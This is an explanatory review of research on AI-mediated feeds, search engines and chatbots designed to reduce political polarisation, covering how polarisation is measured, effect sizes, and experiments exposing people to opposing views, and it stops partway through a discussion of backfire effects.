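# Designing AI-mediated information interfaces that reduce polarisation: balanced presentation, framing and the limits of exposure to diverse views

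## Polarisation, belief rigidity and the case for showing people the other side

Political polarisation is the division of a public into opposed camps. An AI-mediated information interface is any screen on which software chooses, orders, condenses or writes what people read, such as a social media feed, a search engine or a chatbot. For more than a decade, researchers have been building versions that show people political views they do not hold, hoping to make them less hostile to the other side or less fixed in their own opinions. A design that worked could reach many people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users.

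Whether a design works depends a good deal on what "less polarised" means, and people use the word for at least three different things.

### Three meanings of polarisation

Two neighbours, a Democrat and a Republican, could both want stricter background checks on gun buyers, yet each could think the other's party is full of hypocrites and prefer not to have its members round for dinner.

Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Issue polarisation is how far apart, or how extreme, people's positions on policy questions are. Two neighbours who support different parties can agree on background checks for gun buyers and still dislike each other. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, treat the two kinds of polarisation as largely distinct,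 and point out that in some settings hostility grows while disagreement over policy shrinks.

Partisan hostility has grown in the United States. On a survey scale of warmth from 0 to 100, the gap between people's rating of their own party and their rating of the other grew from about 23 points in 1978 to about 41 in 2016. It widened because people cooled towards the other party, not because they came to like their own more. The dislike also extends well beyond politics. In one experiment that Iyengar and colleagues describe, participants chose which of two high-school students should get a college scholarship, and about four in five partisans picked the student from their own party. Even when the student from the opposing party had the higher grade average, 4.0 against 3.5, the chance that a partisan would choose that student never rose above 30%.

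It is much less clear whether ordinary Americans have also moved apart on the issues. Some political scientists find that the average ideological distance between rank-and-file Democrats and Republicans nearly doubled between 1972 and 2004. Others argue that the median citizen is still a centrist on most questions. Iyengar and colleagues decline to take a side.

Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe the two sides to be. Two neighbours who both want background checks may still perceive a wide gap if neither knows the other's view. Studies usually find that people exaggerate the distance. *Perceiving political polarization in the United States* (2015), which draws on more than 30 years of national surveys, reports that Americans consistently overestimate the difference between the two parties' attitudes. The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra found that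 people placed the typical Democrat and the typical Republican roughly twice as far from the centre as Democrats and Republicans placed themselves, according to Pacific Standard's *(Mis)perceiving Political Polarization*.

That finding looks shakier than it once did. Surveys of this kind usually ask only for the position of the typical party member. In *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes* (2024), Dias, Lelkes and Pearl instead had people place 20 tokens for each party along an 11-point scale, with each token representing one imagined party member. Across five studies with 9,405 American adults, participants overestimated and underestimated how extreme the average partisan is about equally often, but they pictured each party, including their own, as less than half as varied as it is. Participants who thought the other party was more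 varied also liked it slightly more. This is only a small correlation, but it suggests that an interface that gives each side a single spokesman could leave readers thinking everyone on the other side believes the same thing.

### Rigid beliefs and one-sided reading

Belief rigidity is unwillingness to revise a belief, or one's confidence in it, when given reasons to. People with moderate views can be as rigid as people with extreme ones, so a design might make people more open to changing their opinions without making those opinions more moderate. One way to measure rigidity is to ask people for their position and how sure they are of it, then ask again after they have read something, as Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) did with simulated debates in *Argumentative Experience*. Someone who still opposes a policy but has gone from certain to fairly sure has shown some flexibility. A lack of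 change is harder to interpret, because the person may be rigid or may simply have read a bad argument.

Selective exposure and confirmation bias both help to keep beliefs from changing. Selective exposure means choosing information that agrees with what one already thinks. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to seek, notice or credit evidence that supports one's beliefs more than evidence that contradicts them. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) trace both to a wish to avoid cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

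The difference matters to a designer because a page can display an opposing article prominently, which partly addresses selective exposure, but the reader can still skim it, or criticise it and then accept an equally weak article from their own side. Shi and colleagues also distinguish a person's general tendency to favour agreeable evidence, which questionnaires can measure, from how that person behaves on a particular topic. Knowing the topic well does not seem to protect against the bias. In the earlier research they review, knowledgeable people tended to be overconfident in their opinions, which can contribute to it.

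The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* uses the communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's definition of an echo chamber as a media space that magnifies the messages inside it and shields them from rebuttal. Someone who reads only partisan newspapers but watches the BBC every evening is not in an echo chamber, because they also hear rebuttals. So nobody can tell from one platform's data alone whether a person is in one.

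A filter bubble is an echo chamber that ranking software creates by personalising what people see without their active choice. The activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser coined the term in a 2011 book because he worried that search engines and feeds would show people more and more of what they already liked. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, and *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "echo chamber" for both. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Changing the ranking can remove a filter bubble, but it will do much less for someone who built their echo chamber on purpose and can return to it.

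### The argument for exposure

The idea that citizens need to meet opposing views is older than any of this software. Hartmann and colleagues connect it to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and to the view that democracies build consensus through a critical exchange of ideas. As a remedy for polarisation, the argument runs in three steps:

1. People see mostly political content that they agree with.
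2. This diet hardens them, in their opinions, in their feelings about the other side, or in both.
3. Showing them the other side should therefore soften them.

The evidence that people see only their own side's news is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. The Reuters Institute estimates that between 6 and 8 per cent of the British public are in politically partisan online news echo chambers. It also cites a seven-country survey in which only the United States had more than a tenth of respondents relying solely on partisan sources. In every country surveyed, more people used no online news at all than were in a partisan echo chamber. Search engines and social media generally seem to make people's news slightly more varied, contrary to the filter bubble hypothesis.

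Findings differ on whether people are in echo chambers, and Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 129 studies, found that the answer depends heavily on the method. Studies of who connects with whom on a social network often find echo chambers, while surveys and studies of people's wider media use tend not to. The wider measures are probably the better guide to what people get to see, since hardly anyone gets all their news from one platform. By those measures, only a small group of strong partisans opt into echo chambers, and changes to ranking affect them least.

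Researchers have tested this first step by studying how people search and what they do when a system lets them choose or skip. In the first of two experiments by Sharma and colleagues, 115 people researched a contested topic, such as universal health care, using either a conventional search engine or a chat-based one. Each system drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic, so the researchers could see how much people's queries favoured their existing beliefs and whether the chat format strengthened that tendency.

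The second step is hard to establish by observation, because the people with the strongest views are also the keenest to seek out partisan news. Iyengar and colleagues cite work in which exposure to partisan news made people with extreme attitudes even more extreme. The evidence they report on the internet as a whole is conflicting. One study found that internet access slightly raises hostility between the parties, while another found that hostility grew most among the people least likely to be online. Experiments avoid the problem of self-selection by changing only what people see. Trials that reduce the number of like-minded posts in a feed test the second step directly. So does part of Sharma and colleagues' second experiment, in which some of the 213 participants used a chat system that the researchers had slanted towards the participant's own view.

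Even if both of these steps hold, the third does not follow. Agreeable articles might harden people's views by giving them supporting arguments, and a disagreeable article might harden the same people's views by giving them something to argue against. According to the Reuters Institute's reading of the American research, like-minded content can potentially polarise people, and opposing content can potentially polarise committed partisans too. When people move further towards their original view after encountering the opposing one, it is called a backfire effect.

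Most of the experiments in this field test step three. They include trials of opposing posts or articles, feeds with more content from the other side, balanced chatbot answers and simulated debates. Sharma and colleagues' second experiment also tests this step, in the participants whose chat system argued against them. Studies of tone, and of who appears to be speaking, test the narrower question of which kinds of exposure soften people's attitudes.

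The argument is also somewhat vague about what showing people the other side is supposed to change. A balanced page of arguments about background checks would do nothing for the two neighbours, who already agree. Discovering that they agree might reduce perceived polarisation, but they might still think of the other side as hypocrites.

### Five kinds of interface

Designers tried remedies before today's chatbots existed. ConsiderIt, a system from 2012, set out points for and against in online debates about US state elections. Another design put a warning on search results that might reinforce the reader's opinion, and required an extra action to see them. Sharma and colleagues, summarising such efforts, write that they widen what people read, but often only among people who were already open to other views. The newer experiments mostly use one of five kinds of interface, which differ in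 how much choice they leave the reader.

A ranked feed is a stream of social media posts ordered by software, typically by predicting what each user will click on, like or linger over. Users see posts without asking a question. Any opposing views appear among holiday photographs and jokes, and users can scroll past them without effort. Designers can mainly move posts up or down, remove them or add new ones.

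People who use search at least begin by wanting to know something. An ordinary results page is a list. In Sharma and colleagues' version, each entry showed an article's title and first 200 characters, which is enough for a reader to guess which side the article takes and leave it unopened. A two-column search display, or two-stance retrieval, sorts passages into for and against and shows them side by side. Because both sides are in view at once, readers can favour one only through where they look, so Shi and colleagues tracked their participants' eye movements.

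A chatbot gives a single answer instead of a list of results. The software finds relevant passages, and a large language model, the kind of AI that writes a chatbot's text, condenses them into one reply. Sharma and colleagues point out that this could expose readers to either more or fewer opposing views. When many documents are summarised together, readers can't open only the ones they agree with. But a language model produces the most expected text, which may bias it towards what the user already thinks, and its developers can fairly easily shift the opinions it expresses. Users also still choose the questions, and someone who asks why a policy has failed will probably get a different answer from someone who asks whether it has.

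In a debate between personas, the model speaks as several characters, each with a stated background, who argue while the user reads. Some versions have a few advocates, one for each option, while others resemble a round table of participants from different social or ideological backgrounds. The rationale, according to Shi and colleagues, is that columns of retrieved text leave readers passive, whereas people may follow an argument between characters with more interest and see the dispute as a third party would.

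The last kind is a one-to-one conversation with an AI that disagrees. The model responds to the reasons the user gives for a view, so the opposing case can change with every turn. None of the other four kinds adapts to the user as much. A two-column display shows the same objections to everyone who types the same query, including people who settled those objections years ago. A conversation can reveal which objections a person has never considered, provided that the person keeps talking.

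## Choosing what to reduce and measuring whether it fell

A designer who wants to reduce polarisation must first decide which kind, because an interface can change one kind without changing the others. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American partisans discuss a political issue with a chatbot, and measured three outcomes separately. After some of these conversations, the gap between participants' warmth towards the two parties narrowed, and they thought the parties were closer together on the issue. Their own positions did not shift, so measuring only positions would have missed both changes.

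Other exercises seem to change people's positions more than their hostility. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), some participants debated or wrote from the opposite side's point of view. Two to six weeks later, the changes in their stated positions had shrunk but mostly persisted. Hostility was still detectably lower only among those who had debated from that point of view.

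### The usual scales

Most studies of partisan hostility measure warmth on the same scale as the long-running American surveys. This scale, called a feeling thermometer, runs from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The standard measure of affective polarisation is the thermometer gap, which is a respondent's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other party.

Suppose a Democrat rates Democrats at 80 and Republicans at 30, a gap of 50. After a month with a new interface, the ratings are 79 and 34, a gap of 45. Four of the five points come from warming towards Republicans and one from cooling towards Democrats. Ratings of 75 and 30 would also give a gap of 45, but the whole change would then come from cooling towards Democrats.

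Whether that counts as success depends on the harm the designer wants to reduce. If the harm is favouritism, as with the partisans who gave a scholarship to the weaker student from their own party, a smaller gap is probably an improvement whichever rating moved. If the aim is for people to get on with neighbours from the other party, this Democrat's lower rating of their own party does not help, because they think no better of Republicans than before. Nor would lower ratings of people's own party undo the American trend, which came from people growing colder towards the other party.

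In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed which posts 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. The thermometer gap fell by 1.5 points, partly because people warmed to the other side and partly because they cooled towards their own. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which makes it less likely that participants had just become more negative about everyone. Still, a study should report people's ratings of their own side and the other side as well as the gap.

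Researchers often combine the thermometer with other questions. The registration of that experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev's *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), adds two questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The researchers express each of the four answers as its distance from the average in standard deviations, then combine them into one index. An index tends to be less noisy than a single question, but it is harder to interpret.

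A common measure of issue polarisation is distance from the midpoint of an opinion scale. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support), someone who moves from 90 to 80 goes from 40 points from the midpoint to 30, and so becomes 10 points less extreme. Researchers have to calculate each person's distance before averaging, because a group split evenly between 10 and 90 has an average position of 50 and would look perfectly moderate. The measure also misses some large changes of mind, such as a move from 90 to 10, because both positions are 40 points from the midpoint.

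To measure perceived polarisation, Kim and colleagues had participants write down their own view on an issue, then estimate how much Democrats and how much Republicans would agree with it. Before the conversations, the perceived gap averaged 49.5 points. Reducing it is an improvement only if people had been exaggerating the gap, so it helps to know what each party's supporters really think. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked Democrats and Republicans to answer six questions about green consumer habits and to guess how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats greatly underestimated how keen Republicans were on green products, while Republicans' guesses about Democrats were more accurate.

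### Effect size and sample size

A five-point difference on a feeling thermometer can be large or small, depending on how much people's ratings vary. The effect size d accounts for this by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average.

The Strengthening Democracy Challenge provides a good benchmark. Academics and campaigners submitted 252 ideas to this contest for reducing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 of them in one experiment with 32,059 American partisans. The average treatment lowered hostility towards the other party by 5.0 points out of 100. Scores in the untreated group had a standard deviation of 20.5, so the effect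 size (d) was about 0.24, which researchers usually call small. The most effective treatment was a beer company's video in which pairs of strangers build a bar counter together before learning that they disagree about politics. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* gives its effect as d = 0.53.

The expected effect size determines how many people a study needs. For two groups of equal size, a rough rule is

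n per group ≈ 16 / d²

The rule assumes that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power) and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the significance level). In standard errors these two choices are worth 0.84 and 1.96, and 2 × (0.84 + 1.96)² is 15.7, or about 16. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the rule gives these numbers:

| Effect size d | Thermometer points | People per group |
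|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 6,400 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, which makes it hard for a team to choose between two decent designs. If one design has an effect of 0.20 and the other 0.15, showing that each beats doing nothing takes 400 people per group for the first and about 700 for the second. Showing that the first beats the second takes 6,400 per group, because the difference between them is only 0.05.

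Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 standard deviations on their index. By the rule, they would have needed about 22,000 people per group, more than twice their whole sample. It helped that they surveyed people before the feeds changed as well as after. Much of the spread in thermometer ratings comes from lasting differences between people, and a first survey lets researchers remove that part. If earlier and later ratings have a correlation of r, the number of people needed falls to about 1 − r² of what it was, so a correlation of 0.9 would cut it to about a fifth. They also pooled all five of their ranking methods and compared them with the ordinary feed, as they had said in advance they would.

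Effect sizes from before-and-after studies can look inflated. In one of Lira Luttges and colleagues' experiments, 500 people each spoke for ten minutes with a chatbot representing the other party. Their warmth towards that party rose by 4.3 points, reported as d = 0.37. The megastudy's average shift was larger, at 5.0 points, but its d was only 0.24. The first figure probably uses the spread of individual changes, which works out at about 12 points, instead of the much wider spread of ratings from person to person. Where two studies use the same scale, it is safer to compare points.

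The megastudy's thermometer question covers only the other party, so its point changes are not directly comparable with changes in the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other.

A study that measures many outcomes is also more likely to produce a false positive. With ten independent outcomes and a 5% risk on each, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Researchers therefore register their main outcomes before they see the results. Stray and colleagues registered ten and found significant changes in three. Polarisation fell, time on the platforms changed, and people reported slightly worse experiences on them.

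### Compared with what?

Suppose a chatbot argues against stricter background checks on gun buyers, and its users then rate the other party four points more warmly than a control group does. The meaning of that difference depends on what the control group did in the meantime.

If the control group did nothing, the four-point change could come from any part of the session, including the pleasure of a polite conversation. If the control group chatted with the same bot about something apolitical, both groups had a polite conversation and only the political content differed. A control group that reads the same arguments as plain text shows whether the conversation adds anything to them. The toughest comparison, and the one that matters for a company whose product already shows both sides, is with a balanced display, such as two columns for and against. A design could easily beat no treatment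 and still do no better than that display.

In an experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, 679 Democrats either talked with a chatbot representing a Republican, debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot, or played the video game Space Invaders. Average warmth towards Republicans was 29.2 among those who talked with the Republican chatbot, and 17.0 and 17.1 in the two control groups. So chatting with an AI did not increase warmth by itself, and the political content made the difference. But no group read the same content as an article, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a conversation was necessary.

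Kim and colleagues used a chat with an agreeable bot from the participant's own party as their baseline, because people mostly discuss politics with like-minded members of their own party. This baseline makes sense for comparing a new design with everyday life. However, such a chat might itself increase polarisation, in which case part of the new design's measured benefit would come only from avoiding that increase.

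The second of the megastudy's two control groups showed less hostility than the main one. The difference was between 1.76 and 2.06 points, which were the effects of two of the weaker treatments. Using the second group as the baseline would therefore have lowered the average effect of five points by nearly two.

### Follow-ups and demand effects

Many experiments measure outcomes minutes after the treatment, when any effect is probably near its peak. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* discusses two reasons effects might fade: people may forget what they read, or come across opposing messages in the following days. A designer hoping to change how people feel about their neighbours needs to survey them again weeks later.

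The effects often fade. In another experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, with 1,104 Democrats, the effect on warmth fell from d = 0.46 straight after the conversation to 0.05 a week later. When Kim and colleagues followed up with their participants after at least four weeks, nearly all the differences between the groups had gone.

But an effect that is no longer statistically significant may still exist. By the rule above, a comparison of two groups of 552 can reliably detect effects of about 0.17 or more, so it could easily miss a small lasting effect. When Lira Luttges and colleagues pooled two of their experiments, they found a remaining effect of 0.12 after a week.

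Studies also lose participants between surveys. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. If a new feed annoys the most hostile users into leaving, average hostility falls among those who remain, even if nobody has become less hostile. Researchers check for this by comparing who dropped out of each group. Stray and colleagues found no significant difference, and neither did Kim and colleagues, who kept 82% of their participants.

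Another threat is demand effects, which arise when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Someone who rates Republicans, talks for ten minutes with a courteous Republican chatbot and then sees the same rating question again can probably guess what result the researchers want. A control group that discussed cats and dogs doesn't get that hint, so comparing the groups does not remove the problem.

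Kim and colleagues presented their follow-up survey as an unrelated study, which gave participants less reason to try to please the researchers. This also makes the result harder to interpret, because the initial effects may have faded over the month, or some of them may have only reflected politeness in the first survey.

Researchers can also check survey answers against choices that have real consequences. In the megastudy, participants divided 50 cents between themselves and a stranger from the other party. The control group gave away 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents. Treatments that improved thermometer ratings more also tended to increase giving more, with a correlation of 0.83. Lira Luttges and colleagues had people choose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and contemplating their own death for three minutes, then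 had them do what they chose. Of those who had first chatted about cats and dogs, 61% chose the conversation, compared with 67% of those who had chatted about immigration with a bot from the other party.

Neither check is perfect, because people still know they are in a study and 50 cents is not much to give up. But the checks suggest that the warmer ratings are not just politeness.

### What depolarisation treatments usually achieve

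In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies, including corrections of false beliefs about the other party, conversations with opponents and calls for civility from party leaders. On average, the treatments reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, close to the megastudy's 5.0, and the effect decayed within two weeks. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three quarters of the effect was gone after one week.

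The megastudy's effects lasted somewhat better. Voelkel and colleagues followed up with 8,644 people after about two weeks to test ten of the treatments that had reduced hostility. Six still had a significant effect, and on average 32% of the original reduction remained. The difference may be due to how the treatments were selected, since the ten included the seven strongest and larger effects were more likely to last.

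Holliday and colleagues found in two experiments that giving people more treatment did not produce substantially larger or longer-lasting effects. In one experiment, with 3,500 people, some received several treatments in one sitting. In the other, with more than 5,000, some received a repeat treatment later.

How large a five-point reduction seems depends partly on the comparison. Voelkel and colleagues equate it with about eight years of rising hostility, at roughly 0.6 points a year since 1978. Dartmouth compares the review's similar figure with a 7% rise between the 2016 and 2020 elections alone. The eight-year comparison makes the treatment look rather better than it is, because the historical rise has lasted, while most of the treatment effect disappears within two weeks.

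Holliday and colleagues conclude that treating individuals will not reduce hostility across a society, and that lasting change probably requires politicians to behave differently and incentives to change. Stray and colleagues reply, in effect, that a ranking algorithm is one of those incentives. Their 1.5-point change is small, but a platform could apply such an algorithm to every user and leave it running.

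This distinction seems fair, because a feed that changes every day is not much like a video shown twice, so the booster experiment does not settle the matter. But the feeds were still altered when participants answered the last survey. The feed experiment is evidence that an interface can sustain a small effect for months, but it leaves open whether any effect would remain once the ordinary feed returned.

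### Warmer feelings and democratic attitudes

The American experiments give limited support to the idea that reducing partisan hostility helps protect democracy. Many people care about this hostility because they expect it to do democratic damage. Someone who loathes the other party, for example, might excuse their own side for ignoring an election result.

In *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes*, Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) tested three treatments on 8,385 people. According to Scientific American, these included thinking about a friend from the other party and correcting exaggerated ideas of how extreme its supporters are. The treatments reduced people's dislike of the other party, but not their willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates, give up democratic principles or support political violence.

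The megastudy provides a broader test because it compares 25 treatments, which can show whether those that reduced hostility most also did most for democratic attitudes. Voelkel and colleagues asked 98 academics and 51 practitioners to predict the results. Both groups' forecasts implied a correlation of about 0.5 between effects on hostility and effects on support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. The observed correlation was 0.25. The forecasts implied a similar correlation for support for partisan violence, but the observed one was −0.02. With only 25 treatments, these correlations are imprecise, and 0.25 is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one.

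Three treatments reduced hostility but increased support for undemocratic practices. One of them told people that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict. It cut hostility by 10.2 points, nearly as much as the beer video.

The treatment that most reduced support for undemocratic practices showed people survey data on how few of the other party's supporters favour such practices. It lowered support by 5.8 points. A team choosing only by thermometer scores would have picked the sympathetic video or the exhausted majority treatment instead. A chatbot that corrected beliefs about the other party's policy positions lowered hostility by 3.3 points, less than the average treatment.

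The megastudy provides some evidence that reducing hostility also makes people less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates from their own party. The two effects were correlated across treatments (0.56), but only the four treatments that reduced hostility the most had a significant effect on both.

The United States may also be unusual. In the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?*, Berntzen, a researcher on an experiment in nine democracies, warns against generalising from the United States. In the experiment, people listed things they had in common with supporters of the party they liked least. In Britain, Germany, Poland and Sweden, those who did so became warmer towards those supporters and more supportive of democratic rights or political compromise. There was little sign of these benefits in the United States.

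*Affective polarization and democratic erosion* describes an experiment carried out two weeks before a plebiscite in a country where few people identified with a party. Participants primed to feel more hostile towards the other camp became much less supportive of democracy. This is evidence that hostility can weaken support for democracy, but reducing hostility would not necessarily restore that support.

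## What happens when people are simply shown opposing views

The simplest design only adds content from the other side. Several research teams have tested this on people's real feeds and televisions, mostly in the United States. In one experiment, some participants became more extreme. In others, people became slightly less hostile or slightly more moderate. In one of the largest, people's attitudes did not measurably change.

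### Following the other side on Twitter and Facebook

For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans in October 2017, all of whom visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot (an automated account) that would retweet 24 messages a day for a month, without saying what the messages would contain. Democrats got a bot that retweeted conservatives, and Republicans got one that retweeted liberals. Both drew on a list of 4,176 political accounts belonging to elected officials, opinion leaders, media organisations and non-profit groups. To check whether people were reading, the researchers gave weekly quizzes worth up to another $18, including a question about which animal was in a picture that the bot tweeted twice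 a day and then deleted.

The main outcome was political opinion, not hostility. Participants rated their agreement with ten policy statements on a seven-point scale before and after the month. Republicans who got the offer ended up 0.12 points (about 0.11 standard deviations) more conservative than those who did not. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which was not statistically significant. Both figures are averages over everyone who got the offer, including the 43% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats who turned it down.

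Bail and colleagues also report larger effects for people who complied more fully: 0.19 points for Republicans who followed the bot all month, and 0.60 for the 53 who answered every question about its tweets correctly. Most of this increase probably comes from how the effect is calculated rather than from greater exposure. The method assumes that the offer had no effect on people who did not comply, so it attributes the whole average effect to those who did. A stricter definition of compliance divides that effect among fewer people, which makes the estimate for each person larger.

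For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) surveyed 37,494 American Facebook users in early 2018, then invited some of them to subscribe on Facebook to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, or up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. Levy paid nobody to subscribe, and Facebook's usual algorithm determined which of the outlets' posts people saw. Of those offered outlets from the opposing side, 48% subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets from their own side.

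About two months later, 17,635 people took a final survey. Those offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on an index of affective polarisation than those offered like-minded outlets. The gap between their thermometer ratings of the two parties was 0.58 points smaller, or about one point smaller among people who had subscribed. Their political opinions did not detectably change.

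Levy compared people nudged towards opposing news with people nudged towards their own side's news, so the result does not directly measure the effect of opposing news relative to an ordinary feed. Comparing both groups with a third that got no nudge suggests that most of the difference between them comes from the opposing outlets. But people in the third group were more likely to finish the study, and when Levy allowed for this, the range of possible effects included zero.

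Subscribing to an outlet also didn't guarantee that people would see its posts. Over two weeks, people offered opposing outlets saw 31 extra posts from them, compared with 64 for people offered like-minded outlets. The main reason was that Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets, even after they had subscribed. Visits to the opposing outlets' websites still rose by 79%, from a low base of 1.7 visits a fortnight.

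One of the five ranking methods that Stray and colleagues tested in 2024 added news to people's feeds without depending on subscriptions. It inserted posts from 95 credible news organisations of varied political leanings, matched to each user's interests, so that news made up as much as 15% of the feed. Among the 1,444 people who had this feed, affective polarisation fell by 0.044 standard deviations, close to Levy's result. The method tested exposure to mixed news more than to opposing views. Its designers had hoped to improve people's knowledge of current events, but that knowledge did not increase significantly, and users reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

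### Changing the whole feed, or the channel

Levy's participants saw about two extra opposing posts a day, in feeds where people typically saw more than 160 posts. Other researchers have changed much more of what people see.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users over three months around the 2020 US election. The researchers worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, which had no power to block publication. For about half of the users, Facebook ranked every post from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics lower in the feed. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

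The experiment had no measurable effect on any of its eight main outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. None of the 272 subgroup comparisons was statistically significant. A small sample does not seem to explain these results, because the experiment could have detected a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations, which is smaller than Levy's effect.

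However, removing like-minded posts did not add many opposing ones. Sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap, and the share of content from opposing sources rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, or about 16 more posts a day. Political posts make up about 7% of what the typical American user sees on Facebook, so if the same was true of the extra posts, people probably saw only about one more political post a day from the other side. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether like-minded content hardens people's views than about whether opposing content softens them. Even on the first question it is incomplete because, as Nyhan and colleagues point out, three months of a changed feed cannot undo years of earlier use. Adding like-minded posts might also do more harm than removing them does good.

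When people did see a like-minded post, they were also more likely than the control group to react to it, comment on it or share it.

Saveski, Gillani and colleagues (2021) went further in *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* by replacing people's entire Twitter feeds. They built a browser extension with a "Flip my feed" button, which 1,611 people used. The button showed users the feed of a real left-leaning or right-leaning person, chosen at random from 200. Users could like, retweet or reply as if the feed were their own. After they had scrolled through 50 tweets, the extension displayed a question about how well they could understand why some people might identify with the views in the feed.

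Seeing feeds from the other side led people to engage more but did not improve their understanding. Understanding did increase among people who had first seen a one-sentence prompt asking them to think of a disagreement with a friend if they came across something they disagreed with. The feed alone was not enough even though participants had all chosen to install the extension, and so were probably more curious about the other side than most people are. The measure of understanding is also fairly weak, since people can feel that they understand a view without being able to describe it accurately.

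A television experiment gave people much more exposure to opposing views. In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid 304 of 763 Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, while the rest kept their usual habits. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*.

Columbia Journalism Review reports that the people who switched became more supportive of voting by mail and more critical of Donald Trump and other Republican politicians. They also became less likely to think that Fox would cover negative things Trump had done. But they did not change their party identification or their attitudes on race, climate change and policing.

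Broockman and Kalla attribute the result to what they call partisan coverage filtering, which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes as networks choosing what to report based on whether it helps their side. On this account, CNN could change Fox viewers' minds by telling them about events Fox had left out, without having to win an argument about events they already knew of.

Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) report in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* that the effects faded within two months and affective polarisation did not fall. Their own experiment, with 4,720 people in Türkiye, lasted seven months. They asked most participants to follow a news outlet from the other side, sent them its headlines weekly and rewarded correct answers in monthly quizzes about its stories.

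People moved towards the side of the outlet they were following. Government critics who followed a pro-government outlet became more favourable to the ruling party by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, and 5 percentage points more of them intended to vote for it. Government supporters who followed an anti-government outlet became less favourable to the party by 0.14 points, and 6 percentage points fewer intended to vote for it. More than a year after the experiment ended, only the effects of the pro-government outlets remained. Affective polarisation had fallen after four months, but that change had disappeared by seven months. Bowles and colleagues suggest that reading the other side's news may not be enough to reduce hostility if people's social circles stay the same.

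### Do opposing views backfire?

The Republicans in Bail and colleagues' study moved further towards their own side, an example of the backfire effect. Psychologists had reason to expect something like this from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. The researchers recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one that it does not. Students found the study that supported their view better conducted and more convincing. This tendency to accept supporting evidence easily and look for faults in opposing evidence is called biased assimilation. After reading about both studies, supporters and opponents each reported holding their original views more strongly.

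Biased assimilation can make people more extreme without any backfire. Suppose each study would move a neutral reader by five points, and a supporter of the death penalty gives the opposing study only a fifth of the weight it deserves. If this supporter reads only the opposing study, they move one point towards the other side. If they read both, they move five points towards their own side and one point back, which leaves them four points more extreme. Lord and his colleagues' students read both, so the study they agreed with could by itself explain why they became more extreme. The students also reported how their own views had changed, which people may not judge accurately. If readers weigh evidence this way, an interface that shows both sides could make some of them more extreme than one that shows only the opposing side.

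Brendan Nyhan, who later led the Facebook experiment, and Jason Reifler appeared to find true backfire. When they gave conservatives a correction stating that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction, the conservatives became more likely to believe that it did (Poynter, 2016).

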